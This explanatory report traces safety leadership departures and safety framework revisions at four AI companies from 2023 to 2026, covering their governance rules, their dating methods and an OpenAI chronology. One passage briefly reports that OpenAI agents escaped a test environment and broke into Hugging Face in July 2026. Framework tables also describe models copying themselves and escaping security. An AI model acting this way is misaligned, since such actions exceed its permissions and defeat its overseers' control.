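# Safety Leadership Changes and Safety Framework Revisions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, 2023–2026

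## What is a safety framework, and who inside a company can change it?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. These capabilities include helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems, and automating AI research so fast that human oversight falls behind, all of which could contribute to very large harms. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published such a policy.

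Four of the best-known AI companies published safety frameworks within a year and a half. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023, according to its page of past versions (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025.

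No law required any of the four companies to write its first framework, and Anthropic (2026) still called its policy voluntary in February 2026. Because the companies wrote these rules themselves, they can also change them, and all four have. Over the same years, many of their safety leaders resigned, moved to other jobs, or had their teams merged or closed. Whether the leadership changes and the revisions could be connected depends on who has the power to change the frameworks, which some companies disclose in much more detail than others.

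### One rule, step by step

The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. In the biology and chemistry rule of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the "if" is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold, labeled High, when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021.

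OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a new model has reached that point, and occasionally checks those tests against slower examinations that may involve human experts. If the model has reached it, OpenAI must keep it under stricter security controls and may not release it until safeguards against misuse are in place. OpenAI might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask for, or limit access to people whose identity it has checked. A higher threshold, called Critical, applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

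The other companies build their rules from similar parts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. Meta works backwards from catastrophic outcomes. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version of its framework, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in such an outcome.

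An edit to a rule of this sort could change what the company has to do in several ways, some of them easy to miss. Suppose OpenAI moved its baseline year from 2021 to 2025. A model would then have to outperform the chatbots that novices already had, so fewer models would meet the threshold, even though the list of required safeguards stayed the same. Edits can also raise the standard of evidence or give the final decision to someone else. A framework revision, meaning any published change to the text from a footnote to a full rewrite, is therefore hard to judge by its length. The people best placed to judge or write one are usually those who run the safety work.

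### The formal routes

Anthropic has the most explicit rule. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. On paper, small edits go through the same process as a full rewrite.

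The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Besides proposing updates, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, handles reports that colleagues have broken it, and decides how to interpret it. The officer is therefore likely to know best where the current wording causes problems, and can ask the chief executive to join in changing it.

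The Trust is separate from the company's management. Its members hold no equity and are independent of investors, as Anthropic (2026) explained when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined it in July 2026. The board must consult the Trust on amendments, but the Trust has no right under the rule to refuse them. This looks deliberate, because Anthropic gives the Trust a veto elsewhere in the same policy. The Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers for the company's risk reports and, together with the board, any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

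At OpenAI, management decides whether to change the safety framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. OpenAI calls this decision-maker "Leadership". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review Leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's board, by contrast, must approve changes before they are made. OpenAI's clause on updates doesn't specify who may propose one. Under the same appendix, the head of the safety organisation oversees the framework's design with the advisory group but has no vote.

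In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It operates alongside the Preparedness Framework and has its own procedure for changes. Proposals can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the document needs. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of an update.

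OpenAI's section titled "Update and approval process" does not name an approver. It gives two heads of safety work an explicit right to propose changes, which the Preparedness Framework did not, but they share that right with several other offices, and the lawyers draft the changes. The procedure covers only the newer document, so it is a poor guide to how OpenAI changes the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework.

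Google DeepMind discloses the least. It reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is inadequate or its own compliance has materially weakened. Each review covers whether the framework still suits the risks and whether the company has followed it. "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the result. Google DeepMind does not name those bodies or identify a post responsible for drafting or approving changes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, reasonably calls the new one-paragraph governance section thin.

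In an update on its responsible-AI work, Google (2026) described a Launch Review forum that approves model releases at Google DeepMind, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Either might be among the unnamed bodies that look at framework changes, but this is a guess, because Google describes them in connection with launches.

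Meta, by contrast, makes one person, its Director of Alignment and Risk, responsible for updating the framework, as well as for risk assessments and the reports that accompany new models. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who oversees evaluation and mitigation. Meta promises to review the framework at least once a year. The framework's governance chapter requires the Chief AI Officer to approve a model before the company deploys it, but sets no similar requirement for changes to the framework itself. The board's stated role is general oversight of product and regulatory compliance. Read literally, these rules would let the two executives change Meta's thresholds without anyone else's approval.

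These are the current rules, and a company can change its rules for amending the framework just as it can change any other part. Anthropic's change log records that the October 2024 revision expanded the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the officer who worked on that revision had a narrower role than the one described above. The formal rules also don't show how people influence decisions in meetings. A respected head of safety without a vote may have more influence than a committee with one.

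### How a change of leader could reach the text

A safety leader influences the framework most directly by drafting it. At Meta this is the director's job, and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the right to propose changes. A new leader with different views about which risks matter, or about how much detail a company should promise in advance, would presumably write those views into the draft. Drafting takes time, so the revision ought to come some months after the appointment. New text that adopted positions the leader had argued for earlier would be better evidence of their influence than the timing.

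A safety leader can also obstruct a revision. Under Anthropic's rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes together, so on a strict reading an officer who refuses can keep a proposal from reaching the board. The value of that power depends on how secure the officer's position is. Anthropic describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", but the clause that creates the post doesn't specify who designates them. At OpenAI, a sceptical head of safety can argue against a change, try to persuade the advisory group and hope that the board takes an interest, but Leadership may go ahead regardless. If a leader who had been holding up a revision leaves, it might appear soon afterwards. Outsiders would have trouble recognising that it had been blocked, because public change logs don't record blocked drafts.

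A framework may also need revising just to keep its job titles current. Several of these documents mention particular posts: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI's Head of Preparedness and Head of Safety Systems, and Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk. Appointing a new person to the same post requires no edit. But if the company abolishes the post, renames it or folds the team into another, the text becomes wrong and somebody has to correct it. The reorganisation would then cause the revision, though the revision might not change any threshold or safeguard. Google DeepMind's framework names no posts, so the company could reorganise its safety teams completely without editing it.

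A planned revision could also cause a leader to leave. Staff can see a draft long before the public does. Anthropic need not publish a change until the day it takes effect, and OpenAI's 30-day disclosure period for its governance document starts only once the update is made. Someone who had lost an internal argument over a draft could resign weeks or months before the new text came out. The public record would then show the departure before the revision, just as it would if the departure had cleared the way for the revision, so the order of events can't establish which caused the other.

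A leadership change and a framework revision may also be unrelated. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all committed to yearly reviews, whoever is in charge, so a departure can easily fall close to a revision by chance. If a company revises its framework on the same date each year, a leader who leaves on a random day has a one-in-four chance of leaving within the three months before a revision, and a one-in-two chance of leaving within three months before or after one.

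Leadership changes and framework revisions may also share a cause. A much more capable model or a new law could force a company to rewrite its thresholds and persuade it to put a different person in charge of them. OpenAI lists the factors that inform the yearly assessment of its governance document: changes in law, changes in what models can do, new safeguards, incidents elsewhere in the industry, and new industry standards. Personnel changes are not on the list. This is only weak evidence that they don't prompt revisions, because a company is unlikely to advertise that its safety rules depend on who runs the safety team.

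Outsiders rarely see the drafts or hear the arguments over them. They mostly know when leaders left or arrived and when a new text took effect. How much can they infer from those dates?

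## Which personnel changes and revisions count, and what date should each carry?

A list of personnel changes and framework revisions shows very little until there are rules for which events belong on it and which date each one carries. If the departure of any safety employee counts, almost every framework revision will have one close to it, but counting only people whose job titles appear in a framework excludes most of the departures that people argue about.

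### Who counts as a safety leader

A person counts as a safety leader if they head a team that works mainly on the dangers covered by the company's framework, hold a post to which the framework assigns a duty, or sit on a body that applies the framework. The head of a team must have other people reporting to them, but may lead alone or jointly. The definition includes three alternatives because the four companies organise safety work so differently. If only named posts qualified, no leadership change at Google DeepMind would count, because its framework names no posts.

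Committee seats are the hardest changes to decide whether to count. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so the whole group could turn over in a year without any announcement. Committees also include people who aren't safety staff. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would lead it, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). Altman already had power over the framework as chief executive. It makes sense to count a seat only if gaining or losing it changes what the person can do to the framework's text.

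The personnel changes that count are resignations, dismissals, reassignments, appointments, vacancies, and the dissolution or merger of a team. A departure and the successor's arrival are separate events, because the departure may remove an objection to a revision and the successor may bring a new draft. A vacancy runs from the day a post becomes empty to the day someone fills it, and during that time the company may have nobody whose job is to propose or resist changes. Closing a team counts even if its head stays on in another job. Outsiders can't always tell whether a team still exists, and in 2026 the status of OpenAI's Preparedness team was in dispute.

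The number of personnel changes counted depends heavily on the inclusion rule, as seven departures from OpenAI in 2026 show. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of safety, the head of ethics and the chief futurist announced within a week in mid-August that they were leaving. Earlier that year, OpenAI fired a woman whom KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* described as a top safety executive. She had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT; OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

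| Departure from OpenAI, 2026 | Only posts named in a framework | The rule above | Anyone working on safety, ethics or AI's long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Head of ethics | No | No | Yes |
| Chief futurist | No | No | Yes |
| Safety executive fired early in the year | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Jasmine Wang | No | No | Yes |
| Tomek Korbak | No | No | Yes |
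| Mikita Balesni | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 1 | 1 or 2 | 7 |

The head of safety probably counts, because OpenAI's governance document lists a Head of Safety Systems, and "head of safety" looks like press shorthand for that post. It is unclear whether the fired executive counts, because her dispute with the company was over sexual content, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. If her team dealt mainly with such content, her departure doesn't count, despite her rank.

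OpenAI dismissed the three researchers together, so the broadest count should also treat their dismissals as one event, which reduces the total from seven to five. Otherwise, a single framework revision a month later would produce three pairs of events instead of one.

### The several dates of one departure

A departure can be dated to the decision, the last working day, the person's announcement, the first press report or the company's confirmation. These dates can coincide or be months apart. Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, announced his departure on 23 October 2024, and *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered it the next day. In this case the press date is a close substitute for the announcement date, but neither shows when Brundage decided to leave or stopped work.

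The right date depends on how the departure might have affected the framework. If a leader had been holding up a revision, the last working day matters most, because the leader can no longer delay it after that. If the leader quit after losing an argument over a draft, the day of the decision matters more. The date of the first press report is usually the easiest to find, but it doesn't matter for either explanation. It makes sense to use the last working day as the main date for a departure and the first working day for an appointment, and to record the other dates alongside it.

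The departure of OpenAI's head of safety was public by 14 August 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said that "OpenAI's head of safety" was at the meeting where he lost his job, around the end of September. He could have meant either the departing head or a successor, so dating the end of the departing head's influence to the August announcement could be wrong by more than six weeks.

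Team closures are even harder to date. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that technology executives lose enthusiasm for such teams, gradually cut their funding, and finally eliminate them in a reorganisation. If so, a team may have been weakened long before the company announces its closure. The closure then needs a start date as well as an end date, and the start date will often be a guess.

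### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni illustrates these rules. Much about the case is public, but its cause is disputed. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the article did not name the researchers, and a later version identified them using anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026).

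OpenAI responded that day, confirming that it had "parted ways with three individuals", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported. It did not name them, and said an investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. In a 9 October post on X, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI defended the decision and used their first names. It called the conduct a significant breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

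On 8 October, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its newest models, and said their contacts with outside safety groups were part of their work. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

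Each of the three also posted a personal explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, which Forlini also reported, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

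Parts of both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have enforced a real rule against conduct that the researchers reasonably thought was normal. Their letter makes a similar complaint, that what was acceptable one month became grounds for dismissal the next. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes they mishandled. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says OpenAI also did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they broke, and it found no report of an outside review. Both sides agree that OpenAI ended their employment, so the event type is dismissal, and the reason should stay marked as disputed.

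It is less clear than their job titles suggest whether the three were safety leaders. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Wang co-led OpenAI's safety cases program; a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Forlini describes her as a program manager on the safety team. Neither description mentions a team that reported to her, and she could have co-led the program without one. Korbak co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy, so he may have had more influence on company policy than some managers. Balesni worked on evaluations and on ways to monitor models' written reasoning. The three addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group as a body that oversees safety, which suggests they were not members.

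None of the three qualifies under the rule above. Because that rule is based on formal position, it misses someone like Korbak, whose influence came from what he wrote. But a rule based on influence would let the person compiling the list decide each case subjectively, probably with the framework revisions already in mind. The dismissals belong in a chronology as a staff event at OpenAI, but not in the count of safety leadership changes.

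Similar cases need the same treatment. In 2024 OpenAI fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed. Aschenbrenner disputed the reason too. He said the company told him it had fired him rather than warned him because of a memo he wrote about security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. Neither man appears to have headed a team. Including the 2026 dismissals because they drew more attention, but omitting those of 2024, would make leadership changes look more frequent in 2026 than they were.

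The joint letter and OpenAI's post put all three dismissals in the week beginning Monday 28 September, and OpenAI had confirmed them by 1 October. Korbak also wrote on Thursday 8 October that the meeting took place "last week", and that a security guard then walked him out of the building.

| Kind of date | October 2026 dismissals |
|---|---|
| Decision | Unknown, but no later than 1 October |
| Last working day | Between 28 September and 1 October |
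| First press report | 1 October |
| Company's confirmation | 1 October without names, 9 October with first names |
| The researchers' joint public account | 8 October |

The event should carry the date range 28 September to 1 October. OpenAI named the three on 9 October, but using that date would place the event eight to eleven days late.

### Dating a revision, and comparing two uncertain dates

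A framework's first edition doesn't count as a revision, since there is no earlier text to compare it with, but its date still matters because every revision must come after it.

A revision may be drafted, approved, published and put into effect on different dates. Anthropic's rule lets outsiders read a new version before it takes effect, while OpenAI may publish a change to its governance document up to 30 days after making it. A safety leader who left OpenAI ten days before it published a change might therefore have left twenty days after the company made it.

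The approval date would be the best one to compare with a departure, because debate over the draft ends then, but outsiders rarely know it. The publication date is the practical choice for all four companies, with the effective date recorded next to it and used alone only when nothing better exists. The start of drafting is usually unknown, which limits the comparison. If a revision appears three weeks after a departure, staff may have almost finished it before the person left.

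Anthropic keeps a change log for its policy. Where a company keeps none, a reader may have to date small edits by comparing saved copies of the document. The edit was made sometime between the last copy with the old wording and the first copy with the new.

When the evidence gives only a range of dates, the entry should record the whole range. Suppose a leadership change happened between days *a* and *b*, and a revision between days *c* and *d*. The lag, the number of days from the change to the revision, is at least *c* − *b* and at most *d* − *a*. If both figures are positive, the leadership change came first, and if both are negative, the revision did. If the range includes zero, the dates don't establish which came first or whether both happened on the same day.

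If OpenAI had revised its framework on 30 September 2026, the lag from the three dismissals would be between −1 and +2 days, and it would be impossible to tell which came first. A revision on 5 October would give a lag of 4 to 7 days, so the dismissals would clearly have come first even though their exact date is unknown.

Team closures can produce much wider ranges. Suppose a team certainly existed on 1 March and had certainly gone by 30 June, and the company revised its framework on 15 April. The lag from closure to revision lies anywhere between −76 and +45 days. Dating the closure to the midpoint, around 30 April, would put the revision about two weeks earlier, but that result depends entirely on the choice of midpoint. Such a pair belongs in a separate group of undecidable cases, and any count of which event tended to come first should leave it out.

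### Stricter, looser, mixed or clarifying

What each revision changed also matters. If the departure of safety leaders weakens frameworks, the revisions that follow should tend to be looser, and a list of dates can't show that. Companies describe their own revisions, but they have an interest in calling them improvements.

A more reliable method is to compare the old and new texts one commitment at a time, asking what each version would require the company to do in every situation where the commitment could apply. The new version is stricter if it requires more in some situations and less in none. It is looser if it requires less in some situations and more in none. It is mixed if it requires more in some situations and less in others, and clarifying if the requirements are the same in every situation.

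A revision that requires a company to test its models every three months instead of every six makes the clause stricter. If the revision also exempts models below a certain size, the clause is mixed, because large models get more tests and small ones get none. Replacing "will pause" with "will consider pausing" makes a clause looser, even if all the company's executives intend to pause.

A revision counts as stricter or looser if all its clauses either move in that direction or merely clarify. If it has both stricter and looser clauses, it is mixed. Subtracting one group from the other would be a mistake, because nine new reporting duties don't cancel out the removal of one promise to halt development. Most long rewrites will be mixed, so the label is of little use without a list of the clauses that matter most.

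Careful readers will still disagree, most often over vague language. If a company replaces a list of required security measures with a duty to take "adequate" ones, one coder will call the clause looser because the company now judges its own compliance. Another may call it mixed because the general duty could cover dangers the old list missed. Changes in who decides are just as hard to classify. Moving approval from the board to the chief executive leaves every threshold unchanged but removes a check, so it could be classified as clarifying or looser. When a company drops a promise it had never kept, the text becomes looser, but the company's behaviour may not change.

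Coders should ideally work without knowing who had just left the company. Someone who knows that the head of safety resigned a month earlier is more likely to read an ambiguous clause as a loosening, which biases the coding toward the pattern it is meant to test. A second coder also helps, but raw agreement overstates reliability because some agreement happens by chance. If two people agree on 16 of 20 clauses and would have agreed on 8 by chance, they have achieved 8 of the 12 possible agreements beyond chance, or about two-thirds.

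### What never reaches the record

Companies publish their frameworks, so a careful search should find most revisions. Personnel changes are reported much less evenly. A resignation from a famous team makes news, but a sideways move may stay private unless somebody tells a reporter. The Information reported even the reassignment of a prominent figure, Aleksander Mądry, as an exclusive (*OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). A less well-known manager could probably have changed jobs without anyone outside the company noticing. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni was a bigger story than their rank alone would have made it, because all three had posted regularly about AI risk in the preceding weeks.

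Uneven press coverage can distort the mix of events as well as the total. Suppose five safety leaders resign from a company and it reassigns five more. If the press reports every resignation but only one reassignment, the public record has six events instead of ten, and resignations make up five-sixths of them instead of half.

Public evidence about why people left is also uneven, because those who leave unhappily have more reason to talk. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that the other safety researchers in a run of resignations there shared his belief that the company was close to building AI as capable as people and was not ready for the consequences. He could not speak for all of them. The pattern of slow defunding that Platformer described has a similar weakness, since it rests on teams whose members went public, and a safety team that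 kept its budget would have given reporters little to write about.

News stories also don't cover heads of safety who stay in the job, but those cases are essential for judging whether departures matter. One way to identify them is to start with the framework revisions, which are easier to find, and record who was leading safety work on each publication date and how long they had been doing so. If the search finds no leadership change, the entry should read "none found" rather than "none".

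## What happened at OpenAI between the November 2023 board crisis and September 2024?

Between October 2023 and September 2024, OpenAI replaced three of the four directors who had fired its chief executive, published its first safety framework, closed the team it had created to control superintelligent AI, and reassigned the head of the team responsible for the framework. It did not revise the framework during this period. This counts against the view that frameworks become weaker when safety leaders leave, since there were many departures and no revisions.

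| Date | Event | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces the Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry | Appointment and new team |
| 17 November 2023 | The board removes Sam Altman as chief executive | Change of the person who would later decide on the framework |
| 21 November 2023 | OpenAI agrees to take Altman back, and three directors lose their seats | Departures from a body that would later oversee the framework |
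| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework (beta) | First edition, not a revision |
| 14–16 May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave | Two departures |
| By 17 May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team | Team closure |
| 28 May 2024 | OpenAI creates the Safety and Security Committee | New oversight body |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Mądry to a research job | Reassignment |
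| August 2024 | John Schulman leaves | Departure |
| 16 September 2024 | Altman leaves the committee, which becomes independent of management | Change to an oversight body |

### The team came before the crisis

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, shortly before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The team's job was to test the company's most capable models for catastrophic risks. It would also write and maintain a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", later renamed the Preparedness Framework, covering how the company would test models, what protective steps it would take and who would oversee the work.

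The announcement listed four kinds of danger: persuasion aimed at individuals, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. The finished framework kept these categories but broadened the last to "model autonomy". OpenAI (2023) gave much the same list in its 26 October update for the summit. The archived copy of that update already uses the name Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI may have edited it later. The team announcement still has the old name, so it is safer evidence of the company's plans before the board crisis.

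### Five days in November

On 17 November the board removed Altman, saying in a statement that day that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him (OpenAI, 2023). The four directors were Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chairman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board noted that she already led OpenAI's safety work, along with research and product.

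Employees protested, and late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat, PBS reported. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, took the third seat. Altman's return became official on 29 November, according to Fortune (2023). In a message to staff published by OpenAI, Altman wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, who had lost his board seat but was still chief scientist.

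The directors gave almost no detail at the time. More came out in May 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, went to trial. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Altman said he believed he was completely trustworthy when asked in court.

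The directors' main complaint was that they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them, so the firing wasn't simply a dispute over AI safety. But a board without reliable information can't supervise safety either, and McCauley made roughly this connection in testimony that Piedmont Exedra reported. She described growing doubts about the board's control of the for-profit company when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the same jury she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

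Murati's testimony is the most directly relevant to safety rules. She said Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This was probably the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to approve releases of models above a certain capability level. The jury rejected Musk's claims against the company (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but its verdict did not settle whether each witness remembered events correctly. If Murati did, a model could have skipped a safety review without anyone changing a written rule.

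The November 2023 crisis belongs in the chronology as a leadership change, but it can't be paired with a framework revision because OpenAI had no safety framework at the time. The first one, published on 18 December, allowed the board to reverse the chief executive's decisions, including decisions to amend the framework. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner never held that power, because they had lost their board seats 27 days earlier, or 19 days earlier if counted from the formal date of Altman's return.

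The change of directors could still have affected what went into the framework's first edition. On 6 December, with the new board in place, Mądry outlined the coming framework for a US Senate forum. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) lists five elements: tracking risks through tests, looking for unknown dangers, setting safety baselines, giving the Preparedness team the practical work, and creating an advisory body. The published framework has the same five in the same order. Neither the October announcement nor Mądry's statement specified how dangerous a model would have to be before OpenAI held it back, or how the chief executive and the board would divide the final say. A change of directors was most likely to affect the clauses on these two points, but without a draft from before 17 November, we cannot tell whether the new board tightened them,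 loosened them or left them unchanged.

### What the beta framework required

On the day the 27-page beta came out, Mądry told Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). In the beta, OpenAI (2023) defined four levels of risk in each of the four categories and said its estimates of where those levels should lie were speculative.

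| Category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example by a factor of two | Finds valuable ways into well-defended systems on its own, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in any software, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
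| CBRN weapons | As useful as a textbook or search engine | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training create a known one | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or does all the technical work without people |
| Persuasion | Matches a low-quality article | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Matches a person able to change opinion across a country | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest |
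| Model autonomy | Takes single steps when told to | Completes varied chains of tasks and acquires resources, or does simple, well-specified coding | Does open-ended research work that would bring self-improvement significantly closer | Survives and copies itself with little human help, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely alone |

OpenAI would score each model before and after mitigation. For the first score, testers would look for the worst the model could do without safeguards, using specially written prompts and versions of the model trained for the misuse in question. For the second, they would repeat the same tests with the safeguards added. OpenAI committed to testing as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled.

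If a model scored high in any category before mitigation, OpenAI had to protect it better against theft. After mitigation, OpenAI could release the model only if it scored medium or below in every category, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Suppose a model scored high for CBRN weapons before mitigation, medium after it, and low in the other three categories. OpenAI could release it, under tighter security. If the CBRN score stayed high after mitigation, OpenAI could not release the model, even with low scores in the other three categories.

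This rule was firm, but it left OpenAI some leeway. OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible mitigation, so a model too dangerous for the public might still go to selected customers. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI said only that it was "aiming" to keep risk after mitigation at medium or below. The critical level for autonomous research also required a model to work without any human involvement, so a model that did nearly all of a researcher's job would not have reached that level.

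The Preparedness team ran the tests, kept the scores up to date and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. It was also responsible for reviewing the risk levels and suggesting new ones. Any team could propose a change to the framework by submitting the new wording with the evidence for and against it. The proposal then went through the advisory group to the chief executive, whose decision the board could reverse, a process OpenAI still uses. OpenAI also promised to hold safety drills at least once a year and to have outsiders audit the test results.

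Mądry could therefore influence the text more directly than anyone else who worked on safety. Sutskever and Leike had a weaker influence through their Superalignment team, which OpenAI named among the groups that Preparedness should consult about safeguards and among those whose views would inform the scores.

### The May 2024 departures

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and gave it four years to succeed. On Tuesday 14 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would become chief scientist. Leike posted that he had resigned, and his last day was Thursday 16 May, according to an Associated Press story carried by Editor & Publisher. On Friday 17 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment and would fold its work into broader research, according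 to Goldman and Kahn (2024). Campbell later testified that she did not hear of plans to disband the team until the end of 2024, but the May reports are more reliable for the date.

Sutskever said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally, and gave no safety reason. Fortune (2024) quoted him as "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reports that Sutskever had disagreed with Altman about how fast to develop AI. Both accounts could be true, since people who leave on good terms often don't mention their disagreements, but only the first comes from Sutskever himself.

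Leike wrote on the Friday that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and had reached a breaking point, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Silicon Republic reported that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was finding it harder and harder to do important research. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. He listed security, monitoring and preparedness among the neglected subjects, so his complaint also covered work outside his own team that the framework was supposed to govern.

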